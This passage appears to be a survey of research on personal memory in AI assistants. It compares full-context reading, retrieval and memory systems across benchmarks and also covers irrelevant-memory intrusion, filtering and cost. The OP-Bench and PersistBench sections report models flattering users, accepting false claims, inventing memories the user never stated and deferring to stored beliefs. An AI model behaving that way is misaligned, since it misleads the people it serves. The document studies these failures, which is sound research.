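*PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh et al., 2026) compares full context with search on requests for practical guidance from 100 synthetic users. For each user, GPT-5 invented two to five events on one topic, such as the steps in opening a shop. It also invented four to eight stages in which the user changed in two respects, such as moving from local to national interests and from firm principles to flexibility. A smaller model turned each event and stage into a chat. Each history also contains 30 unrelated chats, always including the first and last, so a model couldn't do well just by relying on the most recent chat. Reviewers checked the requests and the evidence by hand. The average history has 42 chats and about 160,000 tokens.

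Each user makes four requests, one of each type, for a total of 400.

| Type of request | What a good answer does | Example | Chats needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-aligned | Suggests a next step that builds on past events | What should I try next in Finnish baking? (The user has already made Karelian pies.) | 4.9 |
| Event-corrective | Notices that the user has mixed up past events | What else is like the flatbreads we made one night with mustard oil? (The flatbreads were a morning meal, and the mustard oil was in a fish curry.) | 3.5 |
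| Trajectory-aligned | Draws on how the user has changed in both respects | How should I describe my style of investing in a short profile? | 6.7 |
| Trajectory-corrective | Points out that a plan goes against the way the user has been changing | Should I take a year's research fellowship in the US? (The user has been putting family in Kraków first.) | 4.4 |

GPT-5 scored each answer for alignment and grounding. Alignment measures whether the advice fits the user's history or, for corrective requests, whether the answer points out the conflict. Grounding measures whether the answer explicitly uses the history as a reason. For corrective requests, grounding is the share of the relevant past events that the answer mentions. "Try a nettle pie" could be aligned, while "try a nettle pie, since you can already make Karelian pies" would also be grounded.

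The table lists alignment first and grounding second. Both searches matched embeddings, with one returning the five closest chats and the other the ten closest turns.

| Model and method (alignment / grounding, percent) | Event-aligned | Event-corrective | Trajectory-aligned | Trajectory-corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no history | 41 / 0 | 2 / 7 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| GPT-5-mini, full context | 67 / 36 | 1 / 11 | 70 / 8 | 19 / 13 |
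| GPT-5-mini, search for chats | 90 / 57 | 3 / 16 | 73 / 13 | 32 / 18 |
| GPT-5-mini, search for turns | 98 / 52 | 2 / 25 | 53 / 6 | 42 / 16 |
| Qwen3-30B, no history | 39 / 0 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Qwen3-30B, full context | 44 / 12 | 0 / 12 | 31 / 0 | 8 / 8 |
| Qwen3-30B, search for chats | 81 / 55 | 4 / 19 | 63 / 19 | 43 / 22 |
| Qwen3-30B, search for turns | 82 / 44 | 8 / 22 | 45 / 7 | 38 / 24 |

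On event-aligned requests, both models did clearly worse with full context than with retrieval. These requests name their topic, which gave the search a cue, and the five chats it returned contained 85 percent of the evidence on average. Qwen3-30B did hardly better with the full history than with no history, and it also did badly with full histories in Zhou and colleagues' LongMemEval runs.

Full context did better on trajectory-aligned requests, at least with GPT-5-mini. Its alignment was 70 percent, about the same as the search for chats (73 percent) and well above the search for turns (53 percent). A change in someone's attitudes may be easier to see in complete conversations than in ten separate remarks. With Qwen3-30B, however, full context scored 31 percent, half the score of the search for chats.

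Every method in the table scored poorly on grounding for these requests. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they asked for a concise answer, which leaves little room for the user's past. The grounding scores are also less certain than the alignment scores. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded a sample of answers, they matched GPT-5's grounding scores about 76 percent of the time, compared with 89 and 82 percent for alignment.

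The search for chats returned 62 percent of the evidence for trajectory-aligned requests, and it did not return all the evidence for any of them. This is mostly because it could return only five chats. These requests need 6.7 chats on average, so even a perfect search would have found only about 75 percent of the evidence.

To give the search more to match, Yu and colleagues also had the model write a hypothetical answer, then searched with the average of the request's vector and the answer's vector. With Qwen3-30B, recall on trajectory-aligned requests rose from 62 to 68 percent, alignment from 63 to 74 and grounding from 19 to 28. Tomasz's assistant could do something similar by guessing that food allergies matter for a trip to Thailand and then searching for them.

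### Having the right chats was not enough

Two oracle conditions removed search errors. The model received exactly the chats that contained the evidence in one, and a short summary of the same evidence in the other. The table shows the results for trajectory-aligned requests, with two more models. GPT-OSS-120B has no full-context score because some histories exceed its context window.

| Model (alignment / grounding, percent) | Full context | Search for chats | The right chats | Summary of the evidence |
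|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 70 / 8 | 73 / 13 | 78 / 17 | 99 / 86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31 / 0 | 63 / 19 | 73 / 26 | 100 / 97 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 69 / 18 | 81 / 26 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 / 75 | 85 / 77 | 56 / 52 | 100 / 100 |

Giving GPT-5-mini the right chats raised alignment by only five points over the search that had missed more than a third of them. The summary raised alignment by another 21 points and grounding by 69. Even with the right chats, the model had to work out from about seven conversations how the user had changed, and it did much better when the summary already described the change.

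The gain probably overstates how much summaries help, though. The judge's instructions also contained a summary of the evidence, apparently the same one the model received, so a model could score well by repeating it. The summary also contained only the evidence for the request at hand, which a real memory system can't know in advance. Real systems scored much lower. With GPT-5-mini on trajectory-aligned requests, A-Mem reached 81 percent alignment and 16 percent grounding, and LightMem reached 38 and 2 percent.

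Claude Opus 4.6 used the full history far better than GPT-5-mini. Averaged over all four types, it reached 72 percent alignment with full context and 82 percent with the search for chats, so search still did better with the strongest reader in the test. On trajectory-aligned requests, it scored lower when given all the right chats and nothing else than with a search that had missed some of them or with the entire history. Missing evidence can't explain that, so the way the text was presented or judged must also have affected the scores.

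On corrective requests, GPT-5-mini almost never told users that they had mixed up past events, even when it had the right chats. In the fellowship case, the search returned all four relevant chats, and GPT-5-mini still called the plan a promising step. Language models tend to accept what a user takes for granted. When the researchers added an instruction that the user's assumption might be wrong, alignment on event-corrective requests rose from 13 percent or less to between 60 and 80 percent across the search and memory systems. Having the model look for inconsistencies before writing its answer raised it to between 87 and 100 percent.

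### Recommendations checked against people's choices

In all of these tests, the users are invented and a judge decides whether the advice suits them. Records of what people later chose give a firmer check, and the PersonaMem tests have moved in this direction. The first version, from 2025, used multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change. The second is the test on which full context beat Mem0 by only seven points. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than a million records of what people did on Meta's social media, such as liking, saving or skipping posts.

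These 200 users are composites of real people. To protect privacy, each history was drawn from the pooled records of about ten people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 then generated personalities, messages, chats and calendars to fit the records. The average history is about 400,000 tokens long.

The task closest to Tomasz's choice among ten novels is to rank 16 posts. One of them is a post that the user reacted to positively soon after the moment of the test, and the others include posts the user skipped or disliked. If the model ranks the right post at position *p*, it scores

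$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\log_2(p+1)}\quad\text{for } p\le 5$$

and zero for anything lower. First place earns 1 and second place 0.63, and a random order would average about 0.18. GPT-5.5 with full context scored 0.334, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

The researchers compared full context with Mem0 and two other methods. In one, the model revised a text summary of the user as it read through the history. In the other, OpenAI's coding agent Codex searched the original records with file tools, in as many rounds as its budget allowed.

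| Task, with GPT-5.5 (scores out of 100) | Full context | Text summary | Mem0 | Codex, searching the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 posts for the user | 33.4 | 29.8 | 25.8 | 35.3 |
| Answer a chat request to suit the user | 46.6 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 52.0 |
| Answer after the user's preferences have changed | 73.1 | 79.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| Recommend something local after the user has moved | 50.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
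| Find a post that the user vaguely remembers | 48.8 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 55.6 |
| Warn the user about a likely mistake | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| All tasks | 53.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 53.2 |

The summary was the best of the four for ordinary chat requests and for changed preferences, using about 5,000 tokens instead of 400,000. This fits the finding of Yu and colleagues that a model uses a condensed description of a user more easily than the raw text. But the summary was almost useless for finding a particular post. Full context and Codex scored almost the same overall, so search over the original records can match reading everything if the model can search again after seeing the first results. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the summary scored higher overall than full context, 51.5 to 47.7.

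The warnings are similar to the reminder about the cello. In one example, the user asks about a train to Newark, but the calendar shows a flight from JFK. None of the eight combinations of model and method scored above 12.5 on such cases, even with Claude Opus 4.8 among the models.

Amazon reviews provide real choices without the blending. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryCD*, collected individual customers' reviews from several years and held back the latest ones. Models had to predict the customer's star rating for a product, rank products by how much the customer would like them, and write the customer's review. The researchers compared full context with five memory systems, but not with a plain search over the original reviews.

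When GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 ranked books, all five memory systems led to better rankings than the full history. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5's first choice scored 0.15 with the full history and 0.18 to 0.23 with the memory systems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference almost disappeared. GPT-5 predicted star ratings more accurately with the full history, with an average error of 0.33 stars, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 with the memory systems. The researchers suggest that a rating depends on many weak hints throughout the history, some of which a memory system discards.

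They also removed the topical cue by having models predict customers' opinions of home and kitchen products from their reviews of other kinds of products. GPT-5 was off by 0.43 stars without any history and by 0.30 with reviews of electronics, where customers care about similar qualities, such as durability and brand. Book reviews barely helped. GPT-5 ranked kitchen products best when it had the reviews of books, electronics and personal care products together, but it predicted stars better with the electronics reviews alone.

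Memory systems were less consistent on this mixed history. Compared with full context, a method that summarises long stretches of the past raised the score for GPT-5's first choice from 0.18 to 0.21 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.14 to 0.21. Mem0 and A-Mem lowered both scores. An assistant that knows only Tomasz's opinions of novels would have little relevant information if he asked which kettle to buy, but his complaints about a phone that broke after a year might help.

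## When irrelevant personal information makes answers worse

The tests of advice mostly showed models missing a personal fact that should have changed the answer. An assistant can also err by using a personal fact that is irrelevant to the question. Suppose Tomasz asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, the unencrypted and encrypted ways of sending web pages. None of his 4,000 entries helps, but a top-5 search still returns five of them.

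A top-k search can return irrelevant entries because it ranks them by similarity but sets no minimum score. An entry that comes first with a score of 0.15 goes into the prompt just as one with 0.9 would, so the model might receive notes about a broken router, a forgotten password and a film about hackers. A top-k search measures only similarity, which *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from admissibility, or whether a memory is a proper basis for answering the question.

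Researchers already knew that irrelevant text distracts language models. *TRACE-Memory* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) cites findings by Shi and colleagues (2023) and Yoran and colleagues (2024), and the team behind the me.bot pilot blamed irrelevant passages for RAG++'s errors on Memory questions. When the text is a user's personal history, the model may answer the question correctly but still mention irrelevant details of the user's life.

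### Unwanted personal touches

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OP-Bench* with 1,700 questions for 20 speakers from the LoCoMo conversations, treating each speaker as the assistant's user.

Of these, 418 test irrelevance. Most concern subjects the user never discussed, such as HTTP for someone who talks about cooking. The other 100 are bait that resembles the user's interests without being about them. For example, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover. Another 400 questions test flattery by inviting the model to agree with a false claim, take the user's side on a moral issue or "remember" something the user never said. The remaining 882 test repetition with different questions about the same interest. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the answers, so near-identical answers score close to 0.

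The software retrieved five entries for each question. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, where a higher score means a more appropriate answer. The average weights irrelevance, repetition and flattery equally.

| Scores out of 100 | No memory | Ordinary RAG | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Bait | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
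| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| False claims | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| One-sided moral claims | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| Invented memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Average | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 |

Across six models, adding memory lowered the average by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. One user, Evan, asked what role young voters would play in future elections. MemU supplied notes that he has children and is making small changes to his diet, and the reply mentioned his children and compared each young vote to one of his "small healthy swaps". Another user, Deborah, asked whether it was proven that gardening can remove all of a city's air pollution within a week. The model received notes about her roses and dahlias and praised her contribution to clean air without correcting the claim.

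The size of the drops depends on how the researchers chose the questions. Annotators compared answers written with and without memory and kept a question only if memory had made the answer worse, which left 1,700 of 4,289 candidates. The scores therefore measure how bad such answers are, but not how often ordinary questions lead to them. The prompt may also have contributed to the drops, because it told the model to act as the user's friend and to use relevant memories to make the reply "personalized and engaging". Some of the flattery doesn't require a history. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 on invented memories when it had no stored memories.

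The three memory systems lost 43 to 61 percent of the score achieved without memory, while ordinary RAG lost 26 to 40 percent. Hu and colleagues observe that the more sophisticated systems summarise the user's character and habits. Such summaries are probably easier to misapply, because "values discipline and small steps" fits almost any answer, while "forty lengths before work" is hard to fit into one about elections. Mem0's figures are less certain because its set-up may have been faulty. In the same study it answered only 6 percent of LoCoMo's ordinary memory questions correctly, compared with 58 percent in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's experiment.

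A minimum similarity score would remove some unwanted entries, since most entries retrieved for the unrelated questions had low similarity. But MemU's entries for the bait averaged around 80 percent similarity, so a cut-off low enough to keep useful entries would have let them through.

Two measurements suggest why models use the memories they are given. In Qwen3-8B, each token of retrieved memory received on average more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention weights don't prove what caused an answer, but Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, found a more direct effect on word choice. A user whose stored preference was for a lively home full of people asked for a Valentine's Day gift for a moody cat. Including the preference gave words such as "reunion" and "lively" a much higher chance of appearing in the answer,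 up from almost none. This was a single case, but the researchers think the cause is general because models tend to repeat words and styles already in their prompt.

### Ignore, support or dominate

Feng and colleagues distinguish three ways a preference can bear on a request. The assistant should ignore the preference if the user would not want it to affect the answer, let it support the answer if general suggestions are welcome too, and let it dominate if an answer that disregards it would be wrong. If Tomasz likes loud drum music and asks for something to help him sleep, the assistant should ignore the preference, even though a search for his audio preferences would easily find it.

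The researchers gave models a request and a preference and asked which of the three applied. They prompted the models to check whether the preference was useful. In a harder version, each request came with several preferences. The last column shows how often the model classified all of them correctly.

| Percent correct | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate | Several preferences, all correct |
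|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 2 |

In the single-preference cases, three of the four models did worse than chance (one in three) at recognising a preference they should ignore. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but four models are too few to establish that trend when one of them contradicts it. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, which scored below DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

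Classifying the preferences by cosine similarity alone gave 36 percent accuracy, which is hardly better than guessing. This fits the results of Okite and colleagues on requests that match nothing in the history. Similarity to the request doesn't identify facts that are off topic but decisive, such as a user's age when the request is for a workout routine, or facts that are on topic but useless, such as loud music when the request is for help with sleep.

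### The same problem without a search

Putting everything in the prompt avoids the top-k rule, but the model must then separate relevant information from irrelevant. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this step on its own in *PersistBench*. They placed all of a user's stored memories, between 4 and 16 short statements, in the prompt before the question, as they believe commercial assistants usually do. With so little text, length can't explain any failures.

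The test has 200 questions that an unrelated memory could distort, 200 where a stored belief could bias the answer, and 100 that require a memory. The researchers ran each question of the first two kinds three times and counted it as failed if any answer was bad.

| Failures in percent | Unrelated memory affected the answer | Model deferred to a stored belief | Model didn't use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
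| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of 18 models | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o's rate in the first column may be low partly because it rarely uses memories, since it also failed to use more than half of the needed ones. But Claude Opus 4.5 did well in both respects, and the two kinds of failure were only weakly related across the 18 models. A model can therefore keep unrelated memories out of its answers without getting worse at using the relevant ones.

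These rates are also far higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers used a search procedure that varied the memories and questions and favoured combinations that caused failures. They then checked those combinations on other models. When they swapped the memories at random between questions as a control, failures from unrelated memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate. This suggests that random memories do much less harm than memories with some thematic link to the question. But 4,000 of Tomasz's entries would probably include a few with such a link to almost any question he asked.

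Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared *SaliMory*, a memory system from Meta that selects and rewrites memories, with putting the full conversation history in the prompt. They added 1,108 questions that invite a personal answer to the LoCoMo test, and an LLM judge sorted the replies. With the full history, 18.2 percent of replies used the user's past well, and 8.0 percent used it badly, by being intrusive, irrelevant or wrong. With *SaliMory*, the figures were 39.8 and 1.4 percent. The most common problem with the full history was that 39.3 percent of replies ignored memories that would have helped.

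But that full-context baseline looks weak. It answered only 33.4 percent of LoCoMo's factual questions correctly, while both models that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested with whole LoCoMo histories got more than 80 percent. The published shares of its personalised replies also add up to 106 percent, so at least one must be wrong.

A comparison within *SaliMory* is better controlled. The system keeps separate stores of facts, preferences and recent details. When the researchers passed all three stores unchanged to the answering model, 28.6 percent of replies used the user's past well. When a trained model first picked the relevant entries and condensed them into a short profile, 39.8 percent did. On average, the profile drew on 1.7 of about 90 entries.

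Vague entries also caused problems. "Has had some health problems" would not help Tomasz's assistant plan a trip to Thailand, but it could prompt a needless warning. When the researchers added a reward for accurate and specific memories to the system's training, the share of vague entries fell from 28.3 to 22.4 percent. Correct answers rose from 65.8 to 69.2 percent, and good personal replies rose from 30.6 to 35.7 percent. On real chats with Meta's assistant, *SaliMory* produced good personal replies only 5.5 percent of the time, three times the rate of the untrained system it was compared with. Many real requests may not need a personal reply.

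### The same evidence in a longer history

The most direct way to measure the effect of irrelevant text is to keep the evidence the same and add other material around it. For *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 conversations in which a user states something, corrects it or asks the assistant to forget it. They asked 2,006 questions twice, first with only the conversation containing the evidence (about 2,600 tokens), then with the same evidence scattered through unrelated chats (about 61,000 tokens in total). The long version also contained passages that resembled the evidence but changed nothing.

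Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.916 in the short version to 0.790 in the long one, Qwen3.6-27B's from 0.914 to 0.790, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.848 to 0.663. GPT-4o's fell less, from 0.850 to 0.794. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher in the long version (0.798) than in the short one (0.790). Hao and colleagues suggest this was because their LLM judge was somewhat unstable and because, in the short version, the model tended to repeat the evidence in detail, including values the user had asked it to forget. On questions about a sequence of several changes, though, DeepSeek's score fell from 0.805 to 0.727.

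Those questions also showed some of the largest losses for other models, with GPT-4.1-mini dropping from 0.890 to 0.727. However, all seven models gave outdated values less often in the long version than in the short one. The extra text therefore seems to have made the changes harder to find and put in order.

On this kind of question, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.879 with the evidence alone and 0.798 with the full history, which added 58,000 tokens of irrelevant text. A keyword search that returned whole chats recovered part of the loss, raising the score to 0.845. When the search returned single turns, the score fell to 0.618, lower than with the full history, because a turn such as "make it Thursday instead" means little without the messages around it.

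### Filtering what the search returns

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum similarity that a memory must reach to enter the prompt. As Pulipaka and colleagues raised this threshold from 0 to 0.6, failures caused by unrelated memories fell from 50 percent of questions to none, and failures from deferring to a stored belief fell from 88 to 14 percent. But failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20 to 97 percent.

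When a separate language model chose the memories, both failure rates changed less. Failures from unrelated memories fell from 50 to 31 percent, while failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 19 to 27 percent. Deference to stored beliefs barely changed. A stored belief is usually about the same subject as the question, so a relevance filter is unlikely to remove it.

Hu and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning up the retrieved entries before the model answers. The most effective method gave the model a prompt with worked examples and had it reason about each entry and delete the irrelevant ones.

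| GPT-4o-mini (scores out of 100) | OP-Bench, unfiltered | OP-Bench, filtered | LoCoMo, unfiltered | LoCoMo, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 42.0 | 56.6 | 77.9 | 69.4 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary RAG | 56.0 | 57.5 | 48.7 | 44.3 |

The filter helped the two memory systems a good deal but hardly improved ordinary RAG, and all three methods still scored far below the 83.1 that GPT-4o-mini got without any memory. Most of the memory systems' gain came from unrelated questions. With MemU, the score on these rose from 38.0 to 79.5, while the score on invented memories rose only from 22.3 to 26.4. On LoCoMo, where the questions do depend on the history, the filter lowered all three methods' scores by 3 to 9 points. It also took 3.2 seconds on average, about as long as writing the reply.

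Changing the instructions takes almost no time. Pulipaka and colleagues told models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary, which reduced unwanted use but also suppressed useful personalisation. Instructions refined automatically from examples of failures gave a better balance. They told the model to sort memories into directly relevant, relevant as background and irrelevant, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

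Telling a model to check whether preferences are relevant can also make its answers worse. Feng and colleagues collected cases in which a commercial assistant had misused preferences. With a standard prompt, a model handled all the preferences correctly in 48 percent of these cases, but with a reminder to check whether each preference was relevant, it did so in only 13 percent.

### Deciding whether to use the history at all

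A filter judges the entries that a search has found. Feng and colleagues instead have the model infer whether the user wanted a personal answer, using the wording of the request as a clue. For each possible use *i* of a preference *m* (ignore, support or dominate), their method estimates how likely that use is given the request *q*:

$$P(i\mid q,m)\propto P(q\mid i,m)\,P(i\mid m)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the user would have phrased the request this way if they wanted *i*. The second is how plausible *i* is for someone with that preference. If Tomasz had wanted drum music to fall asleep to, he would probably have mentioned it, so a bare request for "something to help me sleep" counts against "dominate". A language model can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so the method has it rank the three options on each factor and picks the option with the lowest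 total rank.

With GPT-4.1, accuracy on preferences it should ignore rose from 26 to 70 percent, while accuracy on preferences that should dominate stayed about the same (92 and 90 percent). With several preferences at once, GPT-4.1 classified all of them correctly 27 percent of the time, up from 3 percent but far below the 73 percent people achieved. The method also did better on the commercial assistant's failures, getting 73 percent fully correct, compared with 48 percent for the standard prompt. It needs about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step reasoning on every request, even when the history is plainly irrelevant.

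Wang and colleagues trained a system that can return no personal information at all. One small model reads the request and any public information, such as reviews of a book, and writes searches for what is still missing about the user. A second model reads the results and selects a few passages or none. In training, the researchers checked whether the selected passages *S* made a known reference response more likely. If that response has *T* tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the gain per token is

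$$\Delta L(S)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_S(y_t)-\log p_\varnothing(y_t)\right]$$

where *p*ₛ is the probability with the passages and *p*∅ the probability without them. Longer selections incur a penalty, and selecting nothing always earns exactly zero. Passages are therefore worth including only if they improve the prediction by more than they cost.

The system used the empty option in 7.69 percent of cases when it had the least public information, and in 12.53 percent when it had the most. Five volunteers compared responses on tasks drawn from Goodreads, Amazon and Reddit. In all six comparisons with a fixed answering model, they preferred the system to random entries and to BM25 keyword search, and in four of the six they preferred it to embedding search. The results were mixed against using no personal history and against using every candidate passage. Even after training aimed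 at this decision, selective personalisation didn't reliably beat leaving out the user's past. The system also requires training and running two extra models, and the training needs examples of what people wrote.

*Beyond Similarity* describes a filter that needs less computation, called MemGate. It is a small neural network with 9 million parameters that sits between the search and the language model. It uses the vectors of the question and each retrieved memory to weaken the parts of the memory's vector that don't suit the question. It adds very little delay because it doesn't call another language model. In a personal assistant running on GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the rate at which unrelated memories affected answers from 27.0 to 3.5 percent, and the score on LoCoMo rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

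This result is the main evidence that filtering need not discard useful memories, and it comes from the filter's developers. LoCoMo's questions are about things people said in the conversations, so the relevant entries usually resemble the questions. The test does not show whether MemGate would keep the entry about the peanut biscuit when Tomasz asks for a plan for his week in Thailand.

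## How history length and the number of questions change the cost

Model providers charge by the token, so a developer who gives the model the full history pays for all of it again with every question. A search returns about the same amount of text however long the history is. Which method costs less therefore depends on how much history the user has stored and how often they ask about it.

### The first 300 conversations

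A personal history starts empty, unlike the document collections for which researchers developed RAG. In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) of Salesforce estimate that someone who talks to an assistant for an hour a day produces only about 100,000 tokens in four weeks. To find out how long a history can get before it is impractical for a model to read all of it, they wrote 75,336 questions about invented office workers with histories of 2 to 300 conversations. About half of the questions depend on two to six messages in different conversations. They kept a question only if small models could answer it with the evidence but not without it.

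They report in their summary that full context got 70 to 82 percent right even on the hardest multi-message questions, while Mem0 got 30 to 45 percent on histories of under 150 conversations. This comparison doesn't quite match their detailed results, where 30 to 45 percent is Mem0's score on preference questions. Full context got 77 to 90 percent on those questions, nearly all of which depend on a single message.

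Mem0 did worse on questions that needed more scattered facts. At 300 conversations, it answered 61 percent of questions about one stated fact, 38 percent of those that needed three facts and 25 percent of those that needed six. Full context scored 84, 75 and 83 percent on the same three groups. If Mem0 found each fact independently with probability 0.61, the formula r^m would give 23 percent for three facts and 5 percent for six. The actual decline was smaller, which fits the earlier point that a search often finds or misses similar entries together.

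Pakhomov and colleagues recommend full context for about the first 30 conversations and consider it workable up to about 150. From 150 to 300 they favour a hybrid method, and beyond 300 they expect retrieval or a memory system to be the practical choice. These limits come from cost and waiting time, since full context was more accurate than Mem0 at every length. As histories grew to 300 conversations, the cost of a full-context answer rose from about 0.1 to 9 cents, and the wait rose from one or two seconds to 23 seconds. A Mem0 answer stayed below 0.2 cents and took three to seven seconds.

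The ranges come from three of Google's 2025 models. At 300 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored within two to six points of the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the cheapest, Flash Lite, scored 24 to 31 points below Flash. The prices are less certain than the accuracy scores because a question to Pro over 300 conversations costs 6.8 cents in one of the paper's comparisons and 52 cents in another.

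The number of conversations is also an imprecise measure of history length, because conversations vary in size. The chats in LongMemEval-S average about 2,000 tokens, so Tomasz's 200,000 tokens would equal about 100 of them, well inside the second range. Conversations in the Salesforce test run to as many as 10,000 tokens, and 20 of that length would hold his three years of notes.

The hybrid method divides the history into blocks of ten conversations. For each question, a model reads every block separately and extracts whatever seems relevant, and a final call answers from the extracts. With Flash and 300 conversations, the hybrid scored 70.8 percent on questions with one indirect clue, such as a broken ankle that should rule out a hike, and full context scored 63.5 percent. When a question needed two such clues, the hybrid fell to 57.7 percent, probably because no single block showed how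 the clues fitted together, and full context scored 65.5 percent.

A model still reads the whole history for every question, so the hybrid saves money only if a cheaper model does the extracting. With Flash Lite extracting, the hybrid scored 63.4 percent on one-clue questions, about the same as full context, at roughly a tenth of the price per token. It saves more time than money because the software can process all 30 blocks at once.

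### One writing against many readings

With prompt caching, a provider can reuse the computation it stored for a recent prompt when a new prompt begins with the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. An assistant can get this discount by putting the history first and the question last.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit built this discount into a cost calculation for *N* questions about the same history:

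$$C_{\text{full}}(N)=F+(N-1)\,c \qquad\qquad C_{\text{memory}}(N)=W+N\,r$$

Full context costs one reading at full price, *F*, and then a cached reading, *c*, for each further question. Mem0 costs one writing phase, *W*, and then a cheap reading, *r*, of about 1,000 tokens per question. For the LongMemEval histories of about 101,600 tokens, with GPT-5-mini answering, *F* is $0.0265, *c* about $0.0036, *W* $0.0435 and *r* $0.0013. Mem0 becomes cheaper when

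$$N>\frac{W-F+c}{c-r}=\frac{0.0435-0.0265+0.0036}{0.0036-0.0013}\approx 9$$

The two methods cost practically the same at nine questions, and Mem0 is ahead from the tenth.

The break-even point falls slowly as histories get longer, from 13 questions at 30,000 tokens to 10 at 100,000 and 9 at both 200,000 and 500,000. Writing and reading both cost in proportion to the length, so the length largely cancels out. At these prices, the break-even point approaches a minimum of about eight questions for very long histories.

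The break-even point is more sensitive to the length of the answers. In the experiments, a full reading cost $0.0293 on average. The history accounted for about $0.0254, leaving $0.0039 for the question and answer, more than three times the amount assumed in the calculation. If GPT-5-mini wrote as much on every cached question, each would cost about $0.0064 and Mem0 would be cheaper from the fifth question.

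None of this counts the price of mistakes, and Mem0 got only 49 percent of these questions right, against 82 percent for full context. Guangren Wang (2026), in *Mnemon*, proposes adding that price by assuming that one full reading repairs each wrong answer:

$$\text{cost per question}=(1-a)+\frac{t}{t_{\text{full}}}$$

Here *a* is the share of correct answers, *t* the number of tokens the model reads and *t*_full the length of the whole history, so the result is a fraction of one full reading. For Mem0 it is 0.51 + 0.01, or about half a full reading per question, compared with a twentieth based on prices alone. The formula holds only if somebody notices the mistake, and a user who gets a plausible but wrong average for 50 meals won't ask for a repair.

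### After the cache expires

Providers keep cached text for a limited time, and the calculation assumes that every question after the first arrives before the cache expires. That is reasonable for an analyst who asks 20 questions about one file in an afternoon, but less so for a user who asks about his boiler on Monday and his dentist on Thursday. If the cache has expired each time, he pays the full price of processing his history for every question.

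| Questions | Mem0 | Full context, cache still valid | Full context, cache expired before each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 26.5 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 53.0 |

Mem0 is now cheaper from the second question. If the user asks several questions per visit, it is cheaper from the second visit, because reading the history twice at full price costs more than writing the memory. For a personal assistant, the break-even point is therefore closer to the second visit than to the tenth question.

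The calculation also assumes a fixed history. But Tomasz adds entries every day, and Mem0 has to extract facts from each one even if he never asks about it.

### Retrieval without the writing cost

Raw-history retrieval avoids most of the writing cost, because it only needs an embedding of each passage. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit paid about 2 cents per million tokens for embeddings, so indexing the 101,600 tokens of an average history would cost about 0.2 cents, compared with 4.35 cents for extracting facts.

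Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, measured how long several systems took to store a conversation of nearly a million tokens, fed in one message at a time. Their raw-history search took 0.33 hours. The fastest memory system took 3.25 hours and the slowest almost 27.

Some of the work shifts to when a question is asked. The search first finds the 128 closest passages by embedding, then runs a reranker, a model that processes the question together with each passage and scores how well they match, and keeps the best 15. In a smaller test with 110 questions, the search took about 2.3 seconds per question, twice as long as Mem0's.

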